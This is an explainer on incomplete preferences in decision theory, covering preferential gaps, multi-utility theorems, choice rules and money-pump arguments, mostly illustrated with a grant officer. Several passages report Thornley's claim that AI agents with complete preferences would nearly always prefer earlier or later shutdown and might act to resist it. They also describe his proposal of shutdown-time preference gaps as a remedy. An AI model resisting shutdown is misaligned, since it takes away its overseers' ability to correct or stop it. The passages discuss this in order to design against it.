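# Incomplete preferences: whether agents keep them or are pushed to complete them

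## What are incomplete preferences, and what would it mean to lose them?

Decision theory studies how agents choose and how they ought to choose, where an agent is anything that picks among options, such as a person, a committee, a firm or a computer program. The standard models assume that an agent can rank any two options, either preferring one or regarding them as exactly equal. An agent has incomplete preferences when, for at least one pair of options, it does neither. Theorists disagree about whether an agent can keep such preferences. Some hold that the unranked pairs expose it to avoidable losses, so a capable agent, or whatever shapes it, will complete the ranking. Others hold that the agent can avoid these losses by following a suitable rule of choice, without changing its preferences.

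The definitions use only one relation, X ≿ Y, which means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. For any pair, X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X can each be true or false, so there are four possible attitudes.

| X ≿ Y? | Y ≿ X? | Attitude | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for X | X ≻ Y |
| no | yes | strict preference for Y | Y ≻ X |
| yes | yes | indifference | X ∼ Y |
| no | no | preferential gap | X ∥ Y |

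An agent's preferences are complete if, for every X and Y, either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X, so the last row never occurs. A single pair for which neither holds makes them incomplete.

Suppose a grant officer scores each proposal separately on its benefits to health and education. Proposal A, a clinic, scores 6 for health and 2 for education, or (6, 2). A better version, A+, scores (7, 3), and a worse one, A-, scores (5, 1). Proposal B, a school programme, scores (2, 7). She prefers A+ to A and A to A-, because in each case the first scores higher on both measures. She has no preference between B and any of the three clinics, because she has no settled view of how many points of education make up for a lost point of health.

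### Telling a gap from indifference

The officer would accept either A or B, but the sweetening test shows that she is not indifferent between them. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defines a sweetening of an option as one that is just like it except for being certainly better in some dimension the agent cares about; a souring is the reverse. If the officer were indifferent between A and B, she would prefer any sweetening of A, such as A+, to B. This follows from transitivity, the condition that if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z then X ≿ Z. Suppose A ∼ B and A+ ≻ A. Then A+ ≿ A and A ≿ B, so A+ ≿ B. If B ≿ A+ also held, then A ≿ B and B ≿ A+ would give A ≿ A+, which contradicts A+ ≻ A. So she would have to prefer A+ to B. Since she does not, her attitude to A and B is a gap.

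A third proposal, C, is for an identical clinic in another district and also scores (6, 2). She really is indifferent between A and C. If A were improved by a point on each count, she would choose it over C every time.

If an agent still has no preference between two options after one is sweetened, its preferences have a gap. If the sweetening does create a preference, that doesn't prove the agent was indifferent, because the sweetening may have been large. For example, raising A's education score from 2 to 8 makes A beat B on both counts, even though there was a gap between the original A and B. An agent is indifferent only if every sweetening, however slight, would create a preference. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives an example using ice cream. He has no preference between pistachio and mint, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet he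 prefers mint with chips to plain mint. However, he would choose pistachio over mint with raisins. He calls preferences like these "locally incomplete", and reserves "globally incomplete" for gaps that no improvement or worsening can close.

### Why one number per grant will not do

A utility function assigns a number to each option so that a higher number means a preferred option and equal numbers mean indifference. No such function fits the officer. If B gets 10, A must also get 10, because any other number would imply a preference between them that she does not have. By the same reasoning, A+ must get 10. But she prefers A+ to A, so A+ needs a higher number than A. Thornley derives the same contradiction for his ice creams and attributes it to the representation, not to a flaw in the preferences.

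Suppose she ranks the options by adding their two scores. A- gets 6, A gets 8, B gets 9 and A+ gets 10. This keeps all her old preferences and adds new ones, including a preference for B over A and for A+ over B. If she triples the weight on health, the clinics get 16, 20 and 24, and B ranks last with 13. If she triples the weight on education instead, the clinics get 8, 12 and 16, and B ranks first with 23. Each of these rankings is a completion, a complete ranking that keeps every strict preference the agent already has and fills the gaps. To lose incomplete preferences, in the full sense, is to adopt a completion, and her present preferences don't determine which one. Economists who would rather keep the gaps use a set of utility functions, as Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001) did in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*.

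### Are gaps a defect?

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a utility theory that does not assume completeness, which he called "perhaps the most questionable" of the usual axioms. He granted that the other axioms also describe real people inaccurately, but he found completeness hard to accept even as an ideal. Some comparisons concern highly hypothetical situations that the person will never face. Others are too complex for intuition, and the person might prefer to make no decision at all. A person might also prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, reverse that preference when the odds are swapped, and decline to name the exact odds at which he switches. Aumann doubted that a rational person must give an answer. Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation*,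 quotes this doubt and drops the axiom as "highly artificial".

Philosophers approached the question through value, asking whether one thing must always be better than, worse than or exactly as good as another. Joseph Raz's example is a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. They don't seem equally good either, because then a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it does not seem to be. Ruth Chang named this reasoning the Small Improvement Argument, and Andersson and Hsieh (2025) set out its steps in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. If A is neither better nor worse than B, and A+ is better than A but not better than B, then A and B are not equally good either, so none of the three usual relations holds between them. A version for preferences is older than the one for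 value. Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and Duncan Luce presented it in 1958, crediting Howard Raiffa.

Chang's *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) sets out several ways to resist the conclusion. Perhaps one career is better, or the two are equal, and we cannot tell which. Perhaps the careers are only imprecisely comparable, as Derek Parfit thought a poet and a historian were. John Broome holds that "better than" is vague, so for some pairs it is neither true nor false that one is better. Chang's own view, defended in *The possibility of parity* (2002), is that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

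These replies are more about value than preference. An officer who is sure that one of the two grants must be better, but has no idea which, may well have no preference between them, and an extra point for A may not give her one. She could complete her preferences by assigning probabilities to the possible answers and ranking the grants by expected value, but discovering that all goods are comparable would not settle whether she has to.

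A different worry is that a gap leaves no reason for choosing either way. Chang reports a widespread belief that people faced with incomparable options can only pick one without a reason. But this assumes that a choice is justified only if it is at least as good as every alternative. Amartya Sen's looser standard requires only that no available alternative be better. By that standard, the officer may fund B or A+, but not A when A+ is available.

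### Lotteries and decision trees

Many choices have uncertain results, and decision theorists model these as lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. A project with an even chance of turning out as A or as A- is the lottery ½A + ½A-. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries meet four conditions if and only if some utility function u represents them by expected utility, so that

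L ≿ M exactly when Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢu(xᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that L and M give to outcome xᵢ. Completeness and transitivity are two of the conditions. Independence is the third: if X ≻ Y, then mixing each of them with the same third lottery Z in the same proportion preserves the preference, so that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z for any p strictly between 0 and 1. The fourth, continuity, requires that if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, the agent prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z. Because the equivalence runs in both directions, the officer does not maximise expected utility for any choice of u. The theorem gives her no reason to change, however. Completeness is one of its premises, and losses of any kind play no part in it.

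Arguments that the officer ought to change, or will, usually involve several choices in a row. Decision theorists draw these choices as a tree. At each node, either the agent or chance selects a branch, and every path ends in an outcome. A plan specifies which branch the agent will take at each node it might reach. Suppose the officer has A, and at the first node she can keep it or trade it for B. If she trades, at the second node she can keep B or trade it for A-. She knows all this from the start. Her three plans end in A, B and A-, and the last is a dominated plan because she strictly prefers A to A-. Yet neither trade on the way to A- goes against her preferences, because there is a gap in her preferences between the two options in each trade. A money pump is a series of choices like this one, in which an agent ends up with something worse than it could have had for free, despite knowing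 the series in advance.

### What a gap looks like from outside

A single choice cannot reveal a gap, and theorists disagree about what a series of choices would show. Truman Bewley and others have developed an account on which an agent with a gap keeps what it has. An officer who starts with A turns down B, and had she started with B, she would have turned down even A+. Her choices are predictable from her starting point, but no complete ranking would produce them. If her ranking were complete, turning down A+ would mean that she likes B at least as much as A+, and therefore more than A, so she should have accepted the trade from A to B.

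Thornley defines preference differently. An agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would choose X deterministically when offered the two, and lacks a preference if and only if it would choose between them stochastically. The officer would then sometimes fund B and sometimes A+ when choosing between those two, but would always fund A+ over A. Thornley points out, against the other account, that some sets of options contain no obvious status quo, as when two applications reach the officer on the same morning.

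The two accounts also differ on what counts as losing a gap. By Thornley's definition, an officer who begins to choose B over A every time has acquired a preference for B, whatever the cause. Someone who thinks preferences are the attitudes behind choices could reply that she has only formed a habit. Thornley uses "preference" as a technical term because he is interested in how artificial agents behave.

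### Three claims that need separate arguments

People who say that incomplete preferences cannot last may mean any of three things. The first is that rationality requires completeness. Gustafsson argues that money pumps can support each axiom of expected utility theory, including completeness. This first claim is about how agents ought to be, so it could be true even if no agent complied.

Another claim is that an agent nobody can exploit will act as if its preferences were complete. This claim is about behaviour, so it could be true of an agent that keeps all its gaps. Suppose the officer trades A for B and then, remembering what she gave up, refuses to trade B for A-. Someone who ranked B above A would have done the same. But how closely she resembles someone with complete preferences depends on how many of her choices one looks at. If she funds B over A+ this year and A over B the next,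 no single complete ranking can account for both choices, although one could account for each choice separately.

The remaining claim is a prediction that the agent will change its preferences, or that its maker will change them, perhaps unintentionally. Thornley considers both possibilities. An agent might notice that money pumps exist and complete its preferences as a precaution, and common training methods can favour agents that choose deterministically. Evidence for the prediction has to come from what agents and training processes do, not from a proof that incomplete preferences are irrational. For instance, some philosophers argue that it is irrational to avoid money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it. Thornley replies that this hardly matters for an artificial agent, so long as it can stick to the plan.

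The prediction matters for artificial agents because, under otherwise mild conditions, an agent with complete preferences will nearly always prefer to be shut down either earlier or later, and may act on that preference. Thornley proposes training agents to have a gap between any two courses of action that end in shutdown at different times, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown. The proposal depends on agents keeping these gaps.

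## How can incomplete preferences be represented with numbers?

No single utility function can represent the grant officer's preferences, but two together can. Let the function h give each proposal's health score and e its education score. The officer likes X at least as much as Y exactly when h(X) ≥ h(Y) and e(X) ≥ e(Y). This rule reproduces her preference for A+ over A and her indifference between the identical clinics A and C. It also reproduces her having neither a preference nor indifference between A and B, because A scores higher on h and B scores higher on e.

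Economists call this a multi-utility representation. It consists of a set U of utility functions such that

X ≿ Y exactly when u(X) ≥ u(Y) for every u in U.

In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that a person may not always be able to say which of two options she prefers, and remarked that a theory that allowed for this would need a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility". They thought this more complicated and less satisfactory than a single function. Aumann noted in 1962 that they had never published the details, and he could not see how to supply them.

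### The multi-utility theorem

Dubra and colleagues, whose paper appeared in its final form in 2004, supplied them for preferences over lotteries. Their outcomes form a compact metric space. Any finite list of outcomes is one, and so is a range of sums of money that includes its end points. They assume that the relation ≿ meets three conditions:

- It is a preorder, meaning that it is transitive and every lottery is at least as good as itself.
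- It satisfies independence, stated here for ≿ instead of ≻: if p ≿ q, then λp + (1−λ)r ≿ λq + (1−λ)r for every lottery r and every λ strictly between 0 and 1.
- It satisfies continuity. If a sequence of lotteries pₙ approaches p, another sequence qₙ approaches q, and pₙ ≿ qₙ at every step, then p ≿ q.

The theorem is that ≿ meets these conditions if and only if there is a closed and convex set U of continuous utility functions such that

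p ≿ q exactly when Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢu(xᵢ) for every u in U.

This result drops the completeness axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, slightly strengthens the continuity axiom, and represents preferences with a set of utility functions instead of one.

The set U can be very large. If a person prefers more money to less but has no settled attitude to risk, her U contains every function that rises with money, however risk-averse or risk-seeking. She has a preference gap between a sure £40 and an even chance of £100 or nothing, and the gap remains if the sure sum rises to £41. Yet she prefers an even chance of £40 or £50 to a sure £40, because every function in U gives the gamble a higher expected utility.

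The proof is easiest to follow as geometry. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, points out that several proofs share the same strategy. Suppose the officer judges a lottery by its expected score on each measure, so that every lottery is a point on a plane. Given independence and continuity, only the difference between two points matters to her. Moving from A to A+ is a change of (1, 1), which she welcomes, and moving from A to B is a change of (−4, 5), which she neither welcomes nor rejects. The changes she counts as no loss make up the quarter of the plane where both numbers are zero or more. Any preorder that satisfies the conditions gives a cone that contains its edges and has no dents. Such a cone is always the overlap of half-planes (half-spaces in higher dimensions), each containing the changes that do not lower the expected value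 of one utility function. Those functions make up U. For an agent with complete preferences, the region is already a half-plane, so one function is enough. Filling the officer's gaps therefore means widening her quarter-plane to a half-plane, which she can do in many ways.

The utility function in the classical theorem is unique up to multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant. Dubra and colleagues prove a matching result for sets of utility functions. For any such set U, let ⟨U⟩ be the set of all functions that one can get by multiplying members of U by non-negative numbers, adding them together, adding constants and taking limits. Two sets U and V represent the same preferences if and only if ⟨U⟩ = ⟨V⟩. For example, the pair {h, e} and the infinite set of all weighted averages of h and e represent the officer's preferences equally well. Any set that represents her preferences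 must contain h and e, up to rescaling, or functions arbitrarily close to them, but her preferences do not determine how many functions lie in between.

The theorem can fail when there are infinitely many outcomes. Dubra and colleagues asked whether it still holds for any set of outcomes if each lottery involves only finitely many of them. Leonetti showed that the theorem then holds when the outcomes are finite in number or can be numbered one, two, three and so on, but fails for every larger set. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, found a similar limit in a more abstract setting, along with an extra axiom that restores the representation.

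### Completions as weights

Aumann's theory of 1962 used a single function and asked less of it. What economists now call an Aumann utility is a function u that meets two conditions for all lotteries p and q:

if p ≻ q then Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) > Σ qᵢu(xᵢ), and if p ∼ q then the two sums are equal.

An Aumann utility gives a preferred option a higher number, but an option can have a higher number without being preferred. The officer's total scores are an Aumann utility, and they put B above A even though she does not prefer B to A. Nobody could tell from the totals alone which rankings reflect her preferences and which result only from adding the scores. But anyone who maximises the function will never choose an option when the officer prefers another one on offer.

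An Aumann utility thus completes the preferences in a way that satisfies expected utility theory. In 1964 Aumann reported that one of his theorems about when such functions behave well was false as stated, though true if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, as h and e define the officer's. Dubra and colleagues later derived the existence of an Aumann utility from their own theorem. They take a countable list of functions from U that is enough to determine all the preferences, scale each one down so that the sum stays finite, and add them up. If p ≻ q, at least one term is larger for p and none is smaller, so the sum is larger for p. An agent that satisfies their axioms can therefore complete its preferences and become an expected-utility maximiser.

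The officer's completions of this kind are easy to list. Each one puts a weight w on health and 1 − w on education, with w strictly between 0 and 1. The end points don't qualify. With w = 1, a proposal scoring (6, 2) would tie with one scoring (6, 5), and she strictly prefers the second. For the three proposals that matter most, the weighted scores are

A+: 7w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 4w
A: 6w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 4w
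B: 2w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 5w

B ties with A+ when 3 + 4w = 7 − 5w, which gives w = 4/9, and with A when 2 + 4w = 7 − 5w, which gives w = 5/9.

| Weight on health | Ranking |
|---|---|
| below 4/9 | B ≻ A+ ≻ A |
| exactly 4/9 | B ∼ A+ ≻ A |
| between 4/9 and 5/9 | A+ ≻ B ≻ A |
| exactly 5/9 | A+ ≻ A ∼ B |
| above 5/9 | A+ ≻ A ≻ B |

Every completion keeps A+ above A, and they differ only on where B goes.

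An officer with a rough idea of the right weight would have fewer gaps in her preferences. If she were sure that w lies between 0.48 and 0.53, every weight in that range would put A+ above B and B above A, so she would have a preference between every two of the three proposals without settling on an exact weight. If her range ran from 0.5 to 0.6, she would have no preference between A and B, but she would prefer A+ to B, so one extra point on each measure would be enough to give her a preference.

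### Local and global gaps

How much an option must improve to close a gap depends on how much the functions in U differ. Suppose the original officer, who allows every weight, adds s points to both of A's scores. A beats B under every weight once s reaches 5, because A then scores (11, 7) against B's (2, 7). Adding five points to education alone would also be enough. No number of points added to health alone would be enough, since a weight on health close enough to zero makes any amount of health count for almost nothing. If her weights ran only from 0.3 to 0.7, adding eight points to health would make A beat B under all of them.

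These gaps are what Thornley calls local. A set of functions can also produce a global gap, which no improvement closes, if it contains unlimited disagreement. Suppose an artificial agent can be shut down early or late, and that a function v scores how well things go in either case. Let U contain, for every real number c, the function

u(x) = v(x) if shutdown is early, and u(x) = v(x) + c if shutdown is late.

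When the agent compares two early outcomes, c isn't added to either, and when it compares two late ones, c cancels out, so in both cases it prefers the outcome with the higher v. When it compares an early outcome with a late one, the late one scores higher if c is a large enough positive number, and the early one scores higher if c is a large enough negative number, whatever the values of v. The agent therefore has no preference between them, however much either one improves. If c were limited to the range from −5 to 5, this global gap would become a local one, and improving either outcome by more than ten points would always close it.

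The same set of functions gives the agent a preferential gap between any two lotteries that differ even slightly in their chance of late shutdown, because a large enough c magnifies the difference. Thornley wants artificial agents to have preferences only between outcomes that end at the same time, and this pattern therefore fits the multi-utility theorem. Completing these preferences would mean picking one value of c, which would fix exactly how much a later shutdown is worth to the agent.

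### When beliefs are imprecise

So far the officer has known the odds and lacked only a way of trading one good against another. A person can also have settled values and no settled view of the odds. Frank Knight distinguished in 1921 between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, which first circulated in 1986, turned the distinction into a theory of incomplete preferences. He kept most of the standard axioms, including completeness for comparisons in which the agent knows the true state of the world, and dropped completeness elsewhere. The result is one utility function u and a closed convex set Π of probability distributions, such that

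f ≻ g exactly when the expected utility of f exceeds that of g under every π in Π.

All members of Π agree wherever objective probabilities exist. The preferences are complete only if Π has a single member.

Suppose a clinic is worth 10 if an epidemic breaks out and 0 otherwise, and the officer puts the chance of an epidemic between 0.3 and 0.6. The clinic's expected worth then lies between 3 and 6. She prefers it to a project with a sure worth of 2, and she prefers a sure 7 to it. She has a preference gap between the clinic and a sure 4, and raising the sure worth to 4.5 does not close it. Bewley uses the theory to explain why people who disagree seldom bet with one another. On the standard theory, two people with the same information and different probabilities should be willing to bet. On Bewley's theory, they can find odds that both prefer to not betting only if their probability ranges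 do not overlap, so the officer could not find such odds with a colleague who puts the chance of an epidemic between 0.4 and 0.8.

An agent can fill these gaps without choosing a single probability. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) described agents that value each option by its lowest expected utility over the whole set of probabilities. The epidemic clinic then has a value of 3 and ranks below the sure 4. The resulting ranking is complete and keeps all of Bewley's strict preferences. It violates independence, because a mixture of two uncertain options can be safer than either, so completing an agent's preferences need not make it an expected-utility maximiser.

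McCarthy and colleagues sort theories by whether they allow incomplete beliefs, incomplete tastes, or both. They place Bewley's theory in the first group, that of Dubra and colleagues in the second, and that of Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane (1995) in the third. In the third group, the set contains pairs of a probability function and a utility function, and an agent prefers one option to another only if every pair favours it. The philosopher Richard Bradley also uses sets of pairs, each made up of a probability function and a desirability function. A desirability function is a utility function that applies to propositions, such as "the clinic opens next year", as well as to outcomes.

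Keeping each probability paired with its weight can change which options the officer can rank. She might trust two advisers equally, one who puts the chance of an epidemic at 0.2 and the weight on health at 0.7, and another who puts them at 0.6 and 0.3. A clinic would gain 10 points for health in an epidemic and nothing otherwise, while a library would score (2, 2) for certain. The clinic is worth 0.2 × 0.7 × 10 = 1.4 to the first adviser and 0.6 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.8 to the second, so both prefer the library, which is worth 2. If the officer kept the probabilities and weights in separate lists and allowed any combination, she would also have to consider 0.6 with 0.7, which makes the clinic worth 4.2, and she could no longer rank the two options.

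### Which options may the agent choose?

A representation describes an agent's preferences, but the agent still needs a rule for choosing based on them. Richard Bradley (2015) compares several such rules in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Optimality permits an option only if it is at least as good as every alternative, so it permits nothing when there are only two options and the agent has a gap between them. Maximality, Sen's looser standard, permits an option if the agent strictly prefers no available alternative to it. E-admissibility, proposed by the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits an option only if at least one function, or probability and utility pair, in the agent's set ranks it best among those available.

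Maximality and E-admissibility can disagree when there are three or more options. Suppose C scores (10, 0) on health and education, D scores (0, 10) and Z scores (4, 4). Z beats C on education and D on health, so the officer prefers neither to Z, and Z is maximal. But under a weight w on health, C is worth 10w, D is worth 10(1 − w) and Z is worth 4. At least one of C and D is always worth 5 or more, so no weight makes Z the best option, and Z is not E-admissible. The same example works for beliefs if C is a bet that pays 10 if an epidemic comes, D is a bet that pays 10 if it doesn't, and Z is a sure 4.

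There is a good argument against choosing Z. If the officer tossed a coin between C and D, her expected scores would be (5, 5), which beats Z on both counts. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, discusses agents who have gaps between every two of three options and yet prefer an even lottery over two of them to the third. The notion of rational choice he favours excludes the third option. A defender of maximality can answer that the coin toss was not one of the officer's options, and that once the coin has landed she will have either C or D, neither of which she prefers to Z. If the toss is an option, maximality excludes Z too. Evren proves, for the kind of preferences he studies, that the two rules agree whenever the agent can choose any lottery over its options. So the disagreement over Z depends on whether an agent that could toss a coin in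 private always has the lottery as an option.

The choice of functions also affects what E-admissibility permits. If the officer's set includes w = 1, proposals scoring (10, 0) and (10, 5) can tie for best by that weight, so the rule permits the first even though she strictly prefers the second. Leaving out the end points removes this problem but creates another. Suppose a budget can produce any pair of scores with h² + e² ≤ 100. No other pair reaches a health score of 10, so (10, 0) is maximal, but the rule excludes it because only the omitted weight w = 1 ranks it best. Evren traces both problems to the representation of Dubra and colleagues. He avoids them by changing the continuity condition, so that U is compact and every function in it respects every strict preference. Gorno's (2017) *A strict expected multi-utility theorem* keeps the original conditions and shows that one can always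 choose a set made up entirely of Aumann utilities.

In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley (not the Bradley discussed earlier) describes a proposal by Sarah Moss on which an agent decides by identifying with one of its admissible completions and choosing whatever that completion ranks best. An agent who decides this way never picks Z. Bradley himself rejects the principle that every maximal option is permissible, though his reasons concern series of choices.

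### The set as a committee

The representation can be pictured as a committee whose members must all agree. Suppose the officer's committee has a health member and an education member, and each can veto any trade that lowers her own score. A trade of A for A+ passes. The health member blocks a trade of A for B, and the education member blocks a trade of B for A+. *Why Not Subagents?* recalls a similar argument about financial markets. If each trader in a market maximises a utility function, outsiders can't make free profits from the market, yet the market as a whole maximises no utility function because its implied preferences are incomplete. The argument also claimed that any system with incomplete preferences that nobody can exploit can be viewed as a market or committee of this kind.

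The committee is equivalent to the multi-utility representation as a way of calculating what an agent prefers, but it is a much weaker account of what goes on inside the agent. By the uniqueness result, a committee with one member for health and one for education has the same preferences as a committee that also has a member for each weighting in between, so we can't tell the two apart from the preferences alone. Even with only four outcomes, a committee may need infinitely many members, because the region of welcome changes can be a round cone, which has no flat sides.

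Duarte extended the theorem to outcomes that are quantum measurements and found that a condition on an agent's overall preferences need not hold for each function that represents them. Suppose one function puts a weight of 0.7 on health in a wet year and 0.3 in a dry one, and another does the opposite. Together they allow the same weights, 0.3 and 0.7, in both kinds of year, but each function alone weights health differently in wet and dry years.

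An agent can also have preference gaps without internal conflict. Seamus Bradley lists several sources, including poor access to one's own preferences, vagueness about the facts and imprecise beliefs. An agent may also have a gap between two options simply because it ran out of time to compare them. The veto adds an assumption to the preferences, namely that there is a current state to fall back on and that the agent keeps it when members disagree. Bewley, who called this inertia, explicitly said that it is an extra assumption and does not follow from rationality. Unlike utility functions, human members could also bargain with each other.

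### Weakening the axioms further

The representations above all keep transitivity. Richard Bradley thinks this is too demanding for an agent with incomplete preferences. His example is a teacher who knows her pupils' marks only as ranges. Ann is clearly better than Bob at mathematics and comparable with him in English, so the teacher ranks her above him. Bob and Carol are each clearly better at one subject, and the teacher ranks them equal. Ann's ranges overlap with Carol's in both subjects, so the teacher leaves them unranked. Transitivity would force her to rank Ann above Carol. But the example depends on ranking Bob and Carol equal. If the teacher left them unranked, as the officer does with A and B, her rankings would not conflict with transitivity.

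Bradley proposes replacing transitivity with a condition from the economist Kotaro Suzumura, which rules out any cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict one. Suzumura proved that preferences can be extended to a complete and transitive ordering if and only if they meet this condition.

Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, study preferences that satisfy independence but can violate both completeness and transitivity. In their model, a person has several selves, each with its own set of probability distributions. A self ranks option f at least as high as option g if f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every distribution in its set, and the person accepts the comparison if at least one self does. The model reduces to Bewley's theory when there is only one self, and gives complete but possibly intransitive preferences when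 each self has only one distribution. Between these extremes, they find that requiring completeness makes the person more willing to accept a comparison, while requiring a mild form of transitivity makes the person less willing.

A small example shows how much such preferences can differ from the usual kind. Five forecasters value five projects as follows, and a person weakly prefers one project to another if at least four of the forecasters value it at least as highly. Each group of four forecasters acts as one of the selves.

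| | I | II | III | IV | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Forecaster 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Forecaster 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Forecaster 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Forecaster 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Four forecasters value II above I, so the person prefers II to I. For the same reason, she prefers III to II, IV to III, V to IV, and I to V. The forecasters split three to two between I and III, so she has a preferential gap between them. Her strict preferences form a cycle, so no complete ranking can keep them all.

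*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports data in which incompleteness and intransitivity appear together. It also states that nobody has yet put a model with both incompleteness and cycles of strict preference into the standard form that uses independence, or tested such a model on data. The first claim seems to conflict with the preferences that Nakamura and Yanagita describe, which satisfy independence and, as the forecasters show, allow both incompleteness and cycles. The second claim seems correct.

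## Can an agent with preferential gaps be money-pumped?

The simplest money pumps target an agent with cyclic preferences, like the person with five forecasters, because such an agent prefers to make every trade it is offered in the pump. The grant officer has gaps in her preferences but no cycle, so an exploiter has to rely on trades that she neither prefers to make nor prefers to refuse.

### The souring and sweetening pumps

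In the simplest such scheme, the officer swaps clinic A for the school programme B, and then B for the worse clinic A-. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump and traces it to Chang's work in 1997. Suppose a colleague offers her the first swap at node 1 and, if she accepts, the second at node 2.

Her preferences permit both swaps but don't require either, so the pump is non-forcing. In a forcing pump, the agent's preferences require her to accept every trade. Gustafsson, who drew this distinction with Nicolas Espinoza in 2010, thinks non-forcing pumps are a poor way to exploit someone. The officer might stop at B, and the colleague would then have given up B for A and gained nothing.

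The pump can still leave her worse off. If she tosses a fair coin at every gap, she ends up with A half the time, B a quarter of the time and A- a quarter of the time. A colleague who values A and B equally loses nothing when she stops at B and profits when she ends up with A-, so he could expect to profit from five out of twenty such grants. The harm a non-forcing pump does depends on how the agent picks when it has no preference.

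The single-sweetening pump replaces A- with A+, a clinic better than A. The officer can keep A or swap it for B, and if she swaps, she can then exchange B for A+. Keeping A is dominated by the plan that ends in A+, but she may still keep it if she compares only A with B at node 1. An officer who always keeps what she has unless she prefers the offer is safe from the souring pump, but here she always ends up with the dominated result.

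Gustafsson would not call this exploitation, because nobody has taken anything from her. The main premise of his money-pump arguments is the Principle of Unexploitability, on which it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept by refusing every offer. He does not treat every dominated plan as a sign of irrationality, because even clearly rational preferences lead to one in some infinite series of trades. His case for completeness therefore relies on sourings.

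### A pump for a cautious agent

An officer who knows the whole tree can use backward induction, predicting her later choices and taking them into account in her earlier ones. This protects an agent with cyclic preferences from the simplest pumps, because it can predict what it will do. But the officer can't predict her choice at node 2 of the souring pump, where she might keep B or take A-.

For such cases, Gustafsson proposes precautionary backward induction, on which it is irrational to choose X over Y if X might lead to something worse than Y might lead to, while Y could not lead to anything worse than X might lead to. "Might lead to" covers only results that the agent could reach without choosing irrationally later. In the souring pump, swapping might lead to A-, which is worse than A, and can't lead to anything better than A, so the officer should keep A. In the sweetening pump, she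 should swap, because she might get A+ and can't end up with anything worse than A.

This reasoning blocks both basic pumps but fails against a decision tree that Gustafsson credits to the economist Peter Hammond. The officer first chooses between two nodes, one offering A- or B and the other offering B- or A, where B- scores (1, 6). At either node, she may choose a worse version of an option available at the other. Caution doesn't help her choose between the nodes, because both carry the same kind of risk. But this pump isn't forcing either, since she may also end up with A or B.

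Gustafsson builds a forcing pump that exploits the officer's caution. This Precaution Money Pump has four offers and needs one more clinic, A--, which scores (4, 0).

| Node | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A- (5, 1) | goes to node 2 |
| 2 | A-- (4, 0) | goes to node 3 |
| 3 | B (2, 7) | goes to node 4 |
| 4 | B- (1, 6) | keeps A (6, 2) |

She starts with A and reasons backwards. At node 4 she has a gap between B- and A, so she might choose either. At node 3 she would accept B, because refusing might leave her with B-, which is worse than B, and can't get her anything better. At node 2 the choice is between A-- and B, and she has a gap between these too, so she might choose either. At node 1, refusing might leave her with A--, which is worse than A-, and can't get her anything better than A-. So she accepts A- at once and loses a point on each measure, though she could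 have kept A by refusing all four offers.

If small payments would not close her gaps either, Gustafsson can repeat the scheme. She then chooses between paying a large sum at the start and facing a long series of these pumps, each costing slightly less than the one before. The same reasoning leads her to pay the large sum.

Gustafsson classes this pump as forcing because he thinks rationality requires her to accept at node 1. But her preferences alone don't require this. She prefers A to A-, and she could refuse every offer without ever choosing an option she likes less than one she turned down. Her reason to accept is caution about her own later choices, so the argument depends on whether rationality requires that caution.

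### Why caution might be required

*Money-Pump Arguments* derives a minimal version of the caution requirement from four premises, which are easiest to follow in the single-souring pump.

The first is that making both swaps is irrational for someone who knows the tree. Gustafsson's version applies whether or not the officer started with A, so it also covers the case in which all the applications arrive on the same morning and she has no status quo to return to.

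He then assumes that if an agent with rational beliefs and preferences makes an irrational series of choices, at least one of those choices is irrational. He calls this the Principle of Rational Decomposition. If only the series were irrational, the agent would not do anything wrong at any particular moment, and a rule against the series would not guide any of its choices.

Wlodek Rabinowicz offers a counterexample. Suppose the officer is undecided between weighting health at 0.3, which ranks B first, and at 0.7, which ranks A first and A- above B. The swap from A to B is an improvement on the first ranking, and the swap from B to A- is an improvement on the second, yet both rankings put A above A-. Gustafsson replies that this officer looks at one choice at a time, which is implausible for someone who knows the whole tree. Rabinowicz then suggests an officer who wrongly expects to keep B.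 Gustafsson answers that the ban on the series still gives her no guidance at any moment.

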